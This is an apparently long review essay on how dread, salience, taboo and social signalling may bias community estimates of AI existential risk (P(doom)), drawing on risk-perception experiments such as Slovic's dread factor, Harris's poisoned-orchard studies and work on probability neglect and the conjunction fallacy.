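# How dread, taboo and salience shift community estimates of worst-case AI outcomes

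## What is being estimated, and how a distortion can be detected

People who work on the dangers of advanced AI often state their P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing an existential catastrophe, meaning human extinction or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. For years these estimates circulated mainly inside the AI safety community, the researchers, funders and writers who try to reduce catastrophic risk from AI. Many of these people came from the overlapping circles of rationalists, who try to reason better about uncertain questions, and effective altruists, who try to work out where money and effort do the most good.

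Estimates of worst-case AI outcomes reached the general public in September 2026. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, resigned with a post that drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment*. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the goals people intend), publicly backed Coxon and put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade at more than 10%. Critics called the figure guesswork, marketing or irresponsible. Their complaints raise a question that researchers can investigate: how much do such estimates depend on evidence about AI, and how much on the horror of the outcome, how easy it is to picture, and the social penalty or reward for saying it aloud?

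### What "doom" covers

People use the same word for at least three worst-case outcomes. Extinction means that AI leads to the death of every human. Permanent disempowerment means that people survive, perhaps even comfortably, but AI systems control the future and humans have no way to regain control. Suffering on an astronomical scale means that enormous numbers of minds, human or otherwise, live in misery, which some people consider worse than extinction.

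Speakers differ over which of these they mean. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) noted that some use "doom" for literal extinction, while others include the collapse of civilisation or the loss of human control over society. Its list did not include astronomical suffering. In *quick polls on agi doom*, an informal poll on the Effective Altruism Forum, about 80% of 21 respondents did not count disempowerment as doom. The sample is tiny and self-selected, but it shows that even people who discuss the subject regularly have no common definition. A commenter in the LessWrong discussion *low p x risk as the bailey for low p doom* pointed out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's definition of existential risk does include a strong form of permanent disempowerment. One person can therefore honestly report a low P(doom) and a high existential risk from the same set of beliefs.

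Hubinger's figure is for the death of all humans within ten years, and it concerns systems that do not exist yet. Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as "low", according to Outlook India's *AI Could 'Kill All Humans'?*. Geoffrey Hinton, who won a Nobel Prize for work on neural networks, has given 10% to 20%, also for extinction, but Axios reported no deadline with it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, told Axios in 2025 that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly", which could include many outcomes short of extinction. Because the three numbers estimate different things, they can't be used to rank pessimism, and Amodei may well think extinction less likely than Hubinger does.

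An estimate also depends on its deadline. Eight days after Hubinger's post, *Stop trusting the extinction math* (Shendruk, 2026) restated "within the next decade" as "by 2030". If the risk were constant over time, 10% over ten years would mean only about 4% by the end of 2030, and about 54% by 2100. A constant rate is unrealistic, since the danger presumably depends on what AI systems can do in a given year, but the example shows how much changing the date alone can change an estimate.

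Estimates also depend on conditions. Paul Christiano, a former head of alignment at OpenAI, wrote in September 2026 that if people build superintelligence (AI far more capable than humans) without more robust alignment, they will permanently lose control of it, and that most people could then die. An overall estimate has to multiply the risk by the probability that each condition is met. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander gives even odds that AI will be able to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs by 2034. Someone who shares that forecast and thinks such AI would bring a 20% chance of extinction soon after it arrived could sincerely say either "20%" or "about 10% by the mid-2030s".

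### What the number means

Many people find it puzzling to put a percentage on an event that can happen at most once. If an urn holds 400 white balls and 600 black ones, the chance of drawing white is 40%, and anyone who doubts it can draw a hundred balls and count, but nobody can repeat the century to check a forecast about it. A subjective probability measures one person's confidence, given everything that person knows. As Alexander stresses in Astral Codex Ten's *In Continued Defense Of Non-Frequentist Probabilities*, it does not show how much the person knows. For example, a coin known to be fair and a coin with an unknown bias both get 50% for heads.

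Odds express the same thing in another form. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and 20% is 1 to 4. They are handy because Bayes' rule, the standard rule for changing one's mind, is a simple multiplication:

new odds = old odds × (chance of seeing the evidence if catastrophe is coming ÷ chance of seeing it if not)

Someone at 1 to 9 who meets evidence twice as likely in a doomed world moves to 2 to 9, or about 18%. The rule also gives "distortion" a fairly exact sense. Anything equally likely in both worlds has a ratio of one and should leave the odds alone. Extinction would be horrible whether or not it is coming, so its horror should not raise the estimate. (It could matter indirectly, by making people work harder at prevention, but that would lower the estimate.)

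Some people are demonstrably good at this sort of judgement. They are well calibrated, which means that about 17% of the events they put at 17% happen. Superforecasters are people with a record of high accuracy in short-range forecasting tournaments. Alexander cites findings that the events they put at 23% happen closer to 23% of the time than to 20%, so rounding their estimates would make them less accurate. But measuring calibration requires many events with known results.

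How much an outcome matters is a separate question from how likely it is, and much of the argument over P(doom) confuses the two. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), the mathematician Timothy Gowers calculates that, with a little over eight billion people alive, cutting the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points saves more than eight million lives in expectation. *AI Experts on Catastrophe Scenarios*, a companion page to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone, treats even a 5% chance as cause for extreme alarm. Neither makes an error about probability. Someone who puts the risk at 1% and gives up a career to reduce it simply cares a great deal about a 1% risk. The error would be to conclude that the risk must be higher than 1% because the outcome would be terrible, or that it must be close to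 zero because one cannot rearrange one's life around it.

### Four influences other than evidence

Dread is the fear that attaches to hazards that feel uncontrollable, catastrophic, fatal and involuntary. It could raise estimates if people judge an outcome more probable because it is worse. It could also make people avoid thinking about the outcome. Gowers admits that he actively resisted thinking about extinction from AI because he feared where it would lead. He wondered whether, if the chance were 30% within five years, he could look his small grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He put off reading *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* for similar reasons. This is one man's account, and he did eventually read the book, but a person who never stops avoiding the subject keeps whatever low estimate they started with.

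Salience is how easily an outcome comes to mind, often because it is vivid, recent or frequently repeated. *AI 2027*, a scenario that Alexander co-wrote in 2025, has an AI release a dozen biological weapons in major cities in mid-2030 and send drones after the survivors. A reader who remembers those scenes may find extinction more likely, though a story adds no evidence. Detail can also make an outcome feel like fiction. The psychologist Steven Pinker opens a sceptical essay, *Will We All Go Together When We Go?* (2026), with the same passage, under the heading "Really? Really?". Many people have no picture of such an outcome at all. *On AI Doom*, an essay arguing against easy dismissal, attributes such dismissal to the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily one can imagine it. A world ten years from now with everyone dead and robots in charge is hard to picture, so it feels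 impossible.

A taboo makes stating, estimating or even considering something an offence in itself. Gold (2026), in *Please stop quantifying your AI existential risk vibes*, reasonably argues that the public hears "10%" from a senior scientist as an expert measurement, even though no field has a record of predicting such events. But Gold also endorses the complaint that technologists who spread this kind of fear are irresponsible, and that complaint would apply equally to an accurate number. Where people accept it, those with high estimates stop sharing them, and the average of the stated estimates falls. A taboo can also raise a group's average, if the group treats low estimates as callous and its sceptics stop sharing theirs.

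Social signalling means stating a number for what it tells others about the speaker. A high P(doom) can show commitment to a cause, a striking forecast attracts attention, and a moderate one sounds sensible. In a resignation post reported in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026), Coxon said that many executives and senior researchers soften their phrasing for the press but express fear in private. A commenter on *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI* had earlier made a similar complaint, contrasting the 1% to 10% risk that the careers charity 80,000 Hours published in 2017 with private correspondence suggesting that more than 80% of specialists put the risk above 10%. Both reports are second-hand, and neither compares the same person's public and private numbers, a comparison needed to measure the gap.

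### The case against using the numbers at all

The usual way to check forecasters, which comes from the psychologist Philip Tetlock, is to tie the forecast to something measurable, set a deadline and wait. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, points out that waiting is unsatisfactory when the forecast is that all humans will die. Nobody would be left to score the forecast if it came true, and survival would not show that a forecaster who said 10% was wrong, because that forecaster expected survival anyway.

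In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that a forecaster has three ways to convince a sceptic: past cases, a theory or personal judgement. An insurer can look at similar drivers, but there are no past cases of extinction by AI. For asteroids, scientists can extrapolate from thousands of small impacts and use physics to work out how large a strike would be catastrophic, but AI risk depends on technology and politics, which nobody can model that way. That leaves personal judgement. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 (XPT), estimates differed by a factor of at least a hundred between the high end of AI experts and the low end of superforecasters, and we cannot tell whom to trust from a good track record on other questions.

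Narayanan and Kapoor support that last step with a thought experiment. Forecaster F always states the true probability. Forecaster G does the same but never goes below 1%, so G overstates the probability of any event rarer than that. If true probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the two differ on only one event in a hundred, and only slightly, so the difference in their scores is small compared with the variation due to chance. They calculate that it would take about a hundred million forecasts to be 95% sure that F outscores G under the logarithmic score, which depends on the logarithm of the probability given to what actually happened. Under the Brier score, the squared gap between forecast and result, it would take about a trillion. They conclude that systematic overestimation of rare risks is undetectable.

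That is too strong, because the enormous totals come from having F and G forecast different events. If both forecast the same questions, most of the luck cancels, because their scores differ only where G hits the 1% floor. A similar calculation then gives a requirement of roughly a hundred thousand questions, or roughly a thousand if every question has a true probability below 1%. Finding a thousand suitable rare events would be a large research project, but a possible one. Skill at forecasting other rare events may still not carry over to AI extinction.

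Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. They argue that AI attracts people who believe it can change the world, that the safety community is insular, and that a high P(doom) has become a way to signal membership in it. They add that scoring rules heavily penalize a forecaster for giving almost no chance to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster has reason to err upward. They put reasons for underestimation in a footnote because they think people who want restrictive policies must justify the high estimates behind them. That is a defensible position on who has the burden of proof, but it doesn't help determine whether the estimates are biased upward or downward.

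Their main worry is how governments use the figures. With billions of lives at stake, even a 1% risk implies an expected loss large enough to justify drastic measures, such as stopping AI development, so a guess can lead to a world-changing decision. Listeners also disagree about what the figures mean. Lina Khan, then chair of the US Federal Trade Commission, described a P(doom) of 15% as techno-optimistic.

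The main reply is that people still judge the risk when they stop giving numbers. An adviser who may not say "5%" will say "unlikely", as Alexander argues, and the listener then has to guess whether that means 5% or 25%. The cognitive scientist Marcus adds that a danger isn't small just because we fail to estimate it well. Narayanan and Kapoor accept much of this. They object to using these particular probabilities in public policy, not to giving probabilities for unique events in principle. But they find it hard to avoid such judgements in their own essay. They assert that restricting AI development is likely to *increase* existential risk, which is a claim about probability, and they call Khan's 15% about a thousand times too high to count as techno-optimism, which implies a cut-off near 0.015%. So the objection succeeds against anyone who treats 10% as a measurement, and Hinton would agree,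 having told CNN that anyone giving such figures is making a wild guess. But it does not show that a policy debate without numbers would rest on better judgements.

Lohn (2026), in *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk*, proposes a middle course. Suppose you have seen three sides of a six-sided die, one with a star and two blank. Judging by those sides, the probability of a star is one in three. The certainty of a star is one in six, because only one side definitely has one, and its plausibility is four in six, because the three unseen sides might have stars too. Lohn would have experts divide their confidence in the same way into certainty of catastrophe (C), certainty of no catastrophe (N) and ignorance (I), which add up to one. The probability of catastrophe is then C/(C+N). A sceptic at 0.1% and a worried expert at 25% could therefore be equally certain of catastrophe, for example if C is 0.0005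 for both, while N is 0.4995 for the sceptic and 0.0015 for the worried expert. They would then disagree only about the case against catastrophe and how much remains unknown. Lohn concedes that experts would still be putting numbers on the unknowable. But the scheme does suggest looking for distortion in how experts treat what nobody knows, where fear and imagination have the most room to affect their estimates.

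### Four signs of distortion

Unreliable estimates may scatter without being biased in any one direction. To show that dread or taboo biases them, researchers have to look for indirect signs, because they can't wait to see whether the worst case happens.

The most direct sign of distortion is an answer that changes with something irrelevant. If two groups get the same evidence and the same question, and only the wording or how bad the outcome sounds differs, then any gap beyond chance between their average answers comes from something other than evidence about AI. Random assignment makes this the clearest of the four signs, but it doesn't show which group's answer is nearer the truth.

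People's estimates may also follow those of the people around them. This pattern is harder to interpret because it could come from conformity, but also from people joining the safety community already worried or learning real arguments there.

Predictable drift is a subtler sign of distortion. Someone who expects to estimate 20% next year should estimate 20% now, because today's estimate should be the average of the estimates they might hold later. If they can reliably foresee the direction of their next revision, their current estimate leaves out something they already expect. A single long climb proves little, since the news may have been bad, and a forecast with a fixed deadline should fall as uneventful years pass. Drift is suspicious when an outsider could have repeatedly predicted the forecaster's revisions from their earlier ones.

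The last way to detect a distortion is to check forecasters' accuracy on related questions that do resolve. Harford describes the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project Tetlock is now part of, in which AI forecasters estimate the chance of AI-caused losses ranging from a billion pounds or a thousand lives up to a tenth of the world's population. They put the chance of AI killing roughly a billion people below 0.5% by 2030 and below 5% by 2050. Those figures are as hard to check as any P(doom), but the questions about smaller losses will resolve within a few years. If a forecaster keeps expecting disasters that don't happen, or keeps missing ones that do, that is some reason to adjust their estimates for larger losses too. How much to adjust depends on how closely a billion-pound accident resembles the end of humanity, which no scoring rule can determine.

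## Experiments on whether worse outcomes are judged more likely

Psychologists studied the fear of hazards long before people were asked to estimate P(doom). Most of their research measures how threatening a hazard feels or how much people will pay to avoid it. Much less of it tests whether people judge an outcome more likely because it is worse.

### Measuring dread

*Perception of Risk* (Slovic, 1987) popularised a method for comparing how people feel about different dangers. Researchers give people a list of hazards, such as nuclear power, X-rays and flying, and ask them to rate each one on several scales, such as whether exposure is voluntary, whether an accident would be fatal, and how well scientists understand the danger. They then use factor analysis, a statistical technique for finding scales whose ratings rise and fall together. If people usually rate the same hazards as catastrophic,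 fatal and dreadful, one factor can replace those three scales with little loss of information.

Slovic's group condensed more than 50,000 ratings in this way and found that two factors accounted for much of the pattern. The dread factor combines dread itself with catastrophic potential, fatality, lack of control and involuntary exposure. The unknown factor covers hazards that are new, hard to observe, slow to take effect or poorly understood by science. In an early survey of 30 hazards, respondents rated nuclear power at or near the extreme on every undesirable characteristic, but rated X-rays, which also involve radiation, as far more benign. Ratings of dread and lethality, along with guesses at the number of deaths, predicted almost perfectly how risky students and members of the League of Women Voters judged each hazard to be.

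However, a rating of riskiness reflects how terrible an accident would be as well as how likely it is. Someone can therefore call nuclear power riskier than driving while knowing that driving kills more people. These surveys show that dread is a large part of what people mean by "risk", but they don't show whether it affects what people expect to happen.

The two factors are also less stable than textbooks suggest. *Public health crisis as a stress test* (2026) applied nine of the standard scales to American attitudes towards COVID-19, mpox and the vaccines against each. Catastrophic impact, fatality and the dread response grouped together for all four topics, but for two of them, lack of control and involuntary exposure formed a separate third factor. People can evidently dread something they feel able to control, and control matters a great deal in the experiments on probability.

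AI-caused extinction would presumably score near the maximum for both dread and unfamiliarity, but studies of public attitudes to AI have mostly measured other things. Gabbiadini (2024) found that perceived social risk and perceived social value affect people's view of AI in opposite directions. *A systematic literature review on risk perception of Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2025), which covers systems built for specific tasks, lists familiarity, trust and privacy among the influences on perceived risk and reports that very few studies have examined how these perceptions form.

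Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three online experiments with more than 10,000 people in the United States and Britain. According to DIZH, a research initiative of Zurich's universities, participants worried more about immediate harms such as job loss and discrimination than about AI threatening humanity, and dramatic warnings didn't reduce those worries. This fits poorly with the expectation that the most dreadful scenario will dominate. Participants may have thought extinction unlikely, or found it too remote to be frightening. The experiments measured concern, so they can't show which explanation is right.

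### Ignoring a probability

The usual explanation for how feelings affect judgements of likelihood is the affect heuristic, the habit of consulting one's emotional reaction to something to decide how likely it is. Loewenstein, Weber and colleagues (2001) argued more broadly in *Risk as Feelings* that standard theories, in which people combine probabilities with consequences and then choose, leave out the part that emotion plays.

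The best-known demonstration is in *Money, Kisses, and Electric Shocks* (Rottenstreich and Hsee, 2001). The researchers asked people how much they would pay to avoid a chance of a "short, painful, but not dangerous electric shock" in an imagined experiment. The median was $7 for people told the chance was 1% and $10 for those told it was 99%. When the researchers replaced the shock with a $20 penalty, people would pay about 18 times as much to avoid the likelier loss. Payments proportional to probability would have been about 99 times as high in both cases. Both ratios were much lower, but probability hardly affected what people would pay to avoid the shock.

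The legal scholar Sunstein (2002) named this pattern in *Probability Neglect* and applied it to public panics over pesticides, waste dumps and anthrax. In *Dreadful Possibilities, Neglected Probabilities*, Sunstein and Zeckhauser (2010) asked Harvard law students what they would pay to remove a cancer risk from arsenic in drinking water. Students given a plain description offered an average of $241 to remove a risk of 1 in 100,000 and $59 to remove a risk of 1 in a million. Students given a description of the cancer eating away at the internal organs offered an average of $250 and $211. The groups whose sizes are reported had only 13 to 19 students each, so the study is better as an illustration than as proof.

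Later work suggests that some people neglect probabilities and others don't. Suter, Pachur and Hertwig (2015), in *How Affect Shapes Risky Choice*, first asked 82 students in Basel what they would pay to avoid each of 12 drug side effects, from fatigue to memory loss. The students then chose between pairs of medicines with different chances of a side effect, and between pairs of gambles in which the sums they had named replaced the side effects. The two sets of choices should have matched, but students picked the corresponding option only 55% of the time. A model that weighs outcomes by probability, even if it distorts the probability, best described over 90% of students when they chose between gambles, but only about 30% when they chose between medicines. Somewhat over a quarter seemed to avoid the medicine with the worse side effect whatever its chance, and neither the model nor this rule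 described the rest.

However, participants in *A shocking experiment* chose between lotteries that delivered actual electric shocks, and they weighted probabilities much as people in earlier studies had weighted the probabilities of losing money. Imagined shocks may therefore not be a good guide to real ones.

Even where probability neglect is real, it is a different mistake from inflating a probability. A person who pays $7 to avoid a 1% chance of a shock has read that the chance is 1% and may well believe it. The number just has little influence on what they do. Applied to AI, neglect could explain why one person reacts to a 1% P(doom) much as another reacts to 20%, and it supports Narayanan and Kapoor's worry about what governments might do with such figures. It doesn't explain why anyone would *say* 20% when the evidence points to 1%. (It might make people careless about which of the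 two they say, but that would scatter the estimates in both directions.)

### Poisonous apples and sour ones

To find out whether severity raises probability estimates, researchers have to separate it from frequency, because the worst events are usually rare. Radiographers have overestimated the chance that a growth is a malignant tumour, and weather forecasters have overestimated the chance of severe storms. People tend to overestimate rare events of every kind, so these errors may not be due to fear.

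Harris, Corner and Hahn (2009), in *Estimating the probability of negative events*, avoided this problem by using an invented orchard. The doctoral thesis behind the article, Harris's *Investigating the Influence of Outcome Utility on Estimates of Probability* (2009), gives the full details. Participants saw a grid of 2,236 coloured cells, each representing an apple tree. Grey trees bore good apples and yellow trees bore bad ones. For half the participants, the bad apples were only sour. For the other half, they were fatally poisonous, and the farmer's young daughter liked to pick fruit there despite his warnings. Everyone estimated the chance that she would pick a bad apple if she chose a tree at random. The correct answer was the proportion of yellow cells, which was under 5% in one grid, 50% in another and over 90% in the third. There were too many cells to count in a reasonable time,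 but all the evidence was visible and was the same for both groups.

People who read about poison gave higher estimates. The test statistics imply an average gap of roughly five percentage points in the first experiment, which had 73 usable participants, and roughly three points in two repeats with 100 and 227. Both repeats only just reached statistical significance. The orchard experiments therefore showed a small severity effect, the tendency to judge an outcome more probable because it is worse. Closer attention to the poisonous trees can't explain this effect, because the sour-apple group already guessed 13% on average for the grid with under 5% yellow cells, and the threat of poison moved guesses further from the truth.

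The effect disappeared in two experiments that are in the thesis but not the article. In both, a bomber short of fuel had to drop its bomb over a landscape with a river running through it. The bomb would be harmless if it landed in the river, and participants estimated the chance that it would miss. Their estimates did not differ detectably whether the land around the river was a crowded city, where the bomb would kill everyone, or empty fields.

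Harris suspected that the difference lay in control. Nobody in the bomber story can affect where the bomb lands, whereas the farmer might still keep his daughter out of the orchard. In the next experiment, all participants were told the apples were poisonous, and only what the farmer could do varied. In one version he wanted an estimate to help him decide whether to put up an electric fence, which carried a small risk of hurting the girl. In the other he had no options left. Estimates were higher when he still had a decision to make, except on the grid where nearly all the trees were poisonous.

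A final experiment, with 205 usable participants, concerned debris falling from training aircraft onto either a town or wasteland. Participants gave higher estimates for the town when the air force was still choosing a site and had asked for the figure, but not when the site was the only one available. This is limited support for a role of control, because the test of whether control changed the size of the severity effect was not significant.

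If the control explanation is right, it counts against the simplest account of dread. The poisoned child is equally horrifying whether or not her father can build a fence, so horror alone can't produce the difference. Fear normally goes with a lack of control, which is why Slovic's dread factor includes it, so a pure fear effect should have been strongest when the father was helpless. For AI, this would mean that severity inflates the estimates of people who think disaster can still be averted but has little effect on the estimates of fatalists.

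### Professional forecasters

In *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications*, Liefgreen, Jenkins and colleagues (2024) tested 363 weather professionals, 150 in a pilot study in Indonesia and the Philippines and 213 in a main study that added Malaysia and Vietnam. This was closer to testing experts on a subject they know than asking members of the public to guess at coloured squares. Each participant read the numerical probability of an impact, such as flooding, and issued a warning by clicking on a grid. The rows stood for likelihood, from very low to high, and the columns for severity. Forecasters who wanted to stress how bad a flood would be could therefore choose a more serious column without also choosing a likelier row.

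In the main study, forecasters gave severe impacts higher likelihood ratings than minor ones with the same stated probability. But the effect was inconsistent across countries and studies. In the pilot, it appeared in the Philippines but not in Indonesia. In the main study, it appeared in Indonesia and Vietnam but not in Malaysia or the Philippines. More consistently, forecasters in every country who chose a higher severity rating also tended to choose a higher likelihood rating. This correlation is weaker evidence than a comparison in which the experimenter sets the severity.

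Another possible explanation is that forecasters read "high likelihood" as "high for this kind of event". A 40% chance is more remarkable for a catastrophic flood than for puddles. But when the same people later converted warnings back into percentages, they again gave higher numbers to severe impacts, so severity could raise the perceived likelihood both when someone issues a warning and when someone reads it.

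Few of the forecasters seem to have known they were doing this. When offered a choice between a warning that raised the likelihood for a severe impact and one that didn't, between 17% and 32% in each country preferred the first. Their descriptions of their own habits were unrelated to what they had done, and experience with this kind of forecasting made no difference either. An AI researcher's sincere assurance that their P(doom) is unaffected by their feelings about doom is therefore weak evidence, and the same may be true of a sceptic's assurance.

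### Why a careful person might aim high

Harris and Liefgreen's groups both favour an explanation in which people have a sensible reason to judge worse outcomes more likely. A forecaster who is unsure of a probability will probably get it wrong, and an error in one direction may be worse than an error in the other. If the farmer underestimates the number of poisonous trees, his daughter may die, while if he overestimates it, he wastes money on a fence.

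The argument can be made exact. Suppose that each percentage point of underestimation costs *a* and each point of overestimation costs *b*. For a one-off event such as extinction, an "underestimate" has to mean a figure lower than a much better-informed forecaster would give. Call that better-informed figure the true chance, and let F be the forecaster's confidence that it lies below the number they are about to report. Now consider raising the report by one small step. With probability 1 − F the true chance is higher, and the step saves *a*. With probability F the true chance is lower, and the step costs *b*. Raising the report is worthwhile as long as a × (1 − F) is greater than b × F, and it stops being worthwhile when

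F = a / (a + b)

The best report is therefore the a/(a + b) quantile of the forecaster's beliefs. When overestimating and underestimating are equally bad, this is the median, the value that they think the true chance is equally likely to fall above or below. For example, a forecaster might have a median of 1% but see one chance in ten that the true figure is above 10%. If underestimating is nine times as bad as overestimating, a/(a + b) is 9/10 and their best report is the 90th percentile, which is 10%, ten times the median on the same evidence.

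The formula also implies that certainty removes the effect. If someone knows the chance is exactly 1%, every quantile is 1%, so they will say 1% whatever the consequences of error. The wider the uncertainty, the more those consequences can shift the answer, and uncertainty about AI is very wide.

Overstating the probability of a bad outcome may be prudence rather than bias if the report directly triggers an action and the people acting on it won't consider the stakes themselves. A forecaster who suspects that villagers ignore anything below "high likelihood" has a reason to say "high likelihood". But a decision-maker who does consider the stakes doesn't need an inflated number. The farmer can build the fence because a 4% chance of a child dying is intolerable, without convincing himself that the chance is 10%.

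The reported 10% misleads readers who take it as a best guess. In the example, the forecaster's best single probability is the average of all the possible chances, weighted by how plausible each is. That comes to roughly 4%, rather than 1% or 10%, if the beliefs follow a bell curve on the logarithm of the odds. A reader who multiplies 10% by eight billion people gets an expected loss of 800 million lives, while the forecaster's own beliefs imply about 320 million. The reader's figure counts the horror of extinction twice, first in the probability and then in the number of lives. Liefgreen and colleagues make a related point about weather warnings. Recipients have different thresholds for taking action, so an inflated likelihood helps some and harms others, whereas a well-calibrated forecast would let each combine the chance with their own stakes. They don't condemn forecasters who lean towards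 caution, because perfect calibration is probably unattainable.

Forecasters may give a misleading number without meaning to. Harris points to a bargaining experiment in which buyers and sellers of a used truck privately estimated the other side's limit price. Their estimates leaned in the direction that made for a better bargain, although the opponent never saw them and the participants had nothing to gain by misreporting. When they learned the real limits, some participants decided that their opponents were lying. If the consequences of error can change private beliefs in this way, forecasters cannot simply correct for their own caution afterwards, because they have no unaffected estimate to return to.

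These effects can also push estimates down. Liefgreen and colleagues note that forecasters might understate the danger when a red warning is at stake, because such a warning causes disruption. Similarly, an AI researcher may fear that a high estimate will draw mockery or lead to a badly designed ban. If overestimating is nine times as bad as underestimating, the same formula gives the 10th percentile, which in the example would be about 0.1%. The theory predicts that people shift their estimates away from the mistake they most want to avoid, and people in AI disagree about which mistake that is.

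### Optimism and denial

A large body of psychology research appears to contradict the severity effect. Its best-known claim is that people are unrealistically optimistic and expect bad things to happen to somebody else. If this optimism extended to extinction, P(doom) estimates would tend to be too low.

Harris, de Molière and colleagues (2017), in *Unrealistic comparative optimism*, think that the standard evidence for such optimism is largely a product of arithmetic. In a typical study, people compare their own risk with the average person's on a scale from −3 (much less likely) to +3 (much more likely). Individual risks must average out to the average risk, so researchers treat a negative group average as a sign of optimism. But suppose 6% of a group will get a disease, and everyone knows their own future perfectly. The 6% would answer +3, and the other 94% might answer −1. The group's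 average would then be 0.06 × 3 − 0.94 × 1 = −0.76, which looks optimistic even though nobody has made a mistake. For the average to be zero, the 6% would have to answer about +16.

In five studies that accounted for such artefacts, Harris and colleagues found no remaining optimism. Two of the studies found a severity effect, in which people overestimated the probability of severe outcomes relative to neutral ones. Wishful thinking about good outcomes has been similarly hard to detect in the laboratory. The thesis reports four experiments in which making an outcome more attractive did not change its estimated probability. Football fans overrate their own team even when betting money on it, but they may also have spent years taking in flattering information about it.

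Even if this kind of optimism were real, it would concern how people's own risk compares with that of others, and extinction would affect everyone. Denial is a more plausible source of low estimates, but laboratory experiments are badly suited to detecting it. Harris divides a judgement into gathering evidence, forming an estimate and reporting it. The orchard experiments put all the evidence on the screen, so they can detect distortion only in the last two steps. Gowers put off reading about extinction from AI out of fear, and these experiments cannot measure that kind of avoidance because it happens while gathering evidence.

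### From orchards to extinction

The orchard grids never showed a chance much below 5%, and the forecasters read their probabilities off the page. Estimates of extinction can be far lower, and there it makes a great difference whether severity adds to an estimate or multiplies it. Three extra percentage points turn 10% into 13%, which hardly matters, but they turn 0.1% into 3.1%. A proportional increase of a third would leave 0.1% almost where it was. In the first three orchard experiments the gap didn't vary significantly with the proportion of bad trees, which looks more like addition, but nobody should extend that to probabilities a hundred times smaller. (Very small chances also bring problems of their own, such as whether the question asks for a percentage or for "1 in X".)

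The experiments also don't show what happens when the probability is unknown. The formula predicts more distortion as uncertainty grows, but Liefgreen and colleagues list this as still to be tested. Hayakawa and Marian's *Communicating risk* (2022) provides only limited evidence, from medical judgements. In the study, 80 Americans read about illnesses and preventive treatments, with the true frequency of bad effects given for one or the other. Participants rated the effects they found worse as more likely, whether or not they had the relevant figure. But they rated the badness themselves, so the study doesn't show which judgement influenced the other. The results are also evidence against probability neglect, because participants paid more attention to the relevant figures when the outcome seemed worse.

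Most of the participants in these studies were students or members of the public, and the weather forecasters deal with floods and storms, which happen often enough to learn from. AI researchers have no such experience with extinction. But many people in the safety community have been taught to keep probabilities and values separate, which may protect them somewhat.

A closer test would be fairly easy to run. In an earlier experiment on the wording of risk, people read that a sea-level rise was "unlikely, perhaps very unlikely". They took the phrase to mean a higher probability when the rise would submerge an island than when tall cliffs protected it. Researchers could likewise give AI specialists the same account of how AI might permanently take control of the world's economy, but tell half of them that humans then live comfortably and the other half that humans die. All of them would estimate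 how likely the takeover is. If the second group gave higher estimates, the difference could not come from evidence about AI.

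## Experiments on vivid scenarios and detailed stories

The orchard experiments changed how bad an outcome was, while other experiments keep the outcome the same and change how people picture it. Researchers add details to the description of an event, split it into the ways it could happen, or ask people to imagine it. Some of these changes raise estimates and others lower them. These experiments matter for AI because nobody has seen a worst-case outcome, and most people know of it only through arguments and through stories such as *AI 2027*.

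### Imagining an event

In 1973, the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman proposed that people often judge how likely something is by how easily it comes to mind, a shortcut they called the availability heuristic. Someone might estimate the divorce rate by thinking of divorced friends, or a politician's chance of losing an election by thinking of ways the politician could lose. The shortcut often works, because common events are usually easier to remember than rare ones. But an event can also come to mind easily for reasons unrelated to how common it is, such as appearing in a film the person saw recently.

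Carroll (1978), in *The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, tested whether imagining an event is enough to make people think it more likely. Before the 1976 US presidential election, 97 undergraduates imagined either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning. Those who imagined a Carter victory thought it more likely than those who imagined a Ford victory. In another experiment, 93 undergraduates imagined a good or a bad season for a champion college football team. Those who imagined a good season were more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but they did not predict a better season record. Some students also had to explain the imagined event, which made no difference, so the shift apparently came from picturing the event rather than from thinking up reasons for it.

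Trying to imagine an outcome can also make it seem less likely if it is hard to imagine. In *Imagining Can Heighten or Lower the Perceived Likelihood of Contracting a Disease*, first published in 1985, Sherman, Cialdini and colleagues described an invented disease to students. Some read about symptoms that are easy to imagine, such as headaches and aching muscles, and others about ones that are hard to imagine, such as an inflamed liver. Compared with students who only read about the symptoms, those who imagined having the easy ones thought they were more likely to catch the disease, while those who tried to imagine the hard ones thought they were less likely to catch it.

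People evidently treat the effort as information. In a later experiment, people who had to recall twelve examples of their own assertive behaviour found it difficult, and they rated themselves as less assertive than people who recalled only six. The effect disappeared when the researchers gave people a reason to blame the difficulty on something else.

A sceptic who tries and fails to picture exactly how an AI would kill everyone may therefore become more sceptical. The failure is weak evidence, because an AI far more capable than humans might well use methods humans would not think of. People in the safety community have the opposite problem, since many of them have gone over the same scenarios for years. In *Repetition-Related Reductions in Neural Activity during Emotional Simulations of Future Events*, 22 people gave future events they had imagined often an average plausibility rating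 of 2.93, compared with 2.60 for events they had imagined less often. The difference was modest and the events were ordinary personal ones, but the repetition added no evidence that the events would happen.

People may also differ in how readily they imagine rare events of any kind. In an American survey about COVID-19, people who overestimated the share of Americans with red hair were also more pessimistic about the disease. Red hair is unrelated to the virus, so some of the disagreement about COVID-19 probably came from differences in how people judge rare things in general. The same could be true of some disagreement over P(doom).

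### Adding detail

Adding a detail to a prediction can't make it more probable, because the detail also has to come true. But people often judge the more detailed prediction to be more likely, a mistake psychologists call the conjunction fallacy. In *Burdensome Details*, the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky describes an experiment in which 68% of participants thought it more likely that President Reagan would both support unwed mothers and cut funding for local governments than that he would support unwed mothers. The cuts seemed typical of Reagan, so including them made the whole prediction sound more like him.

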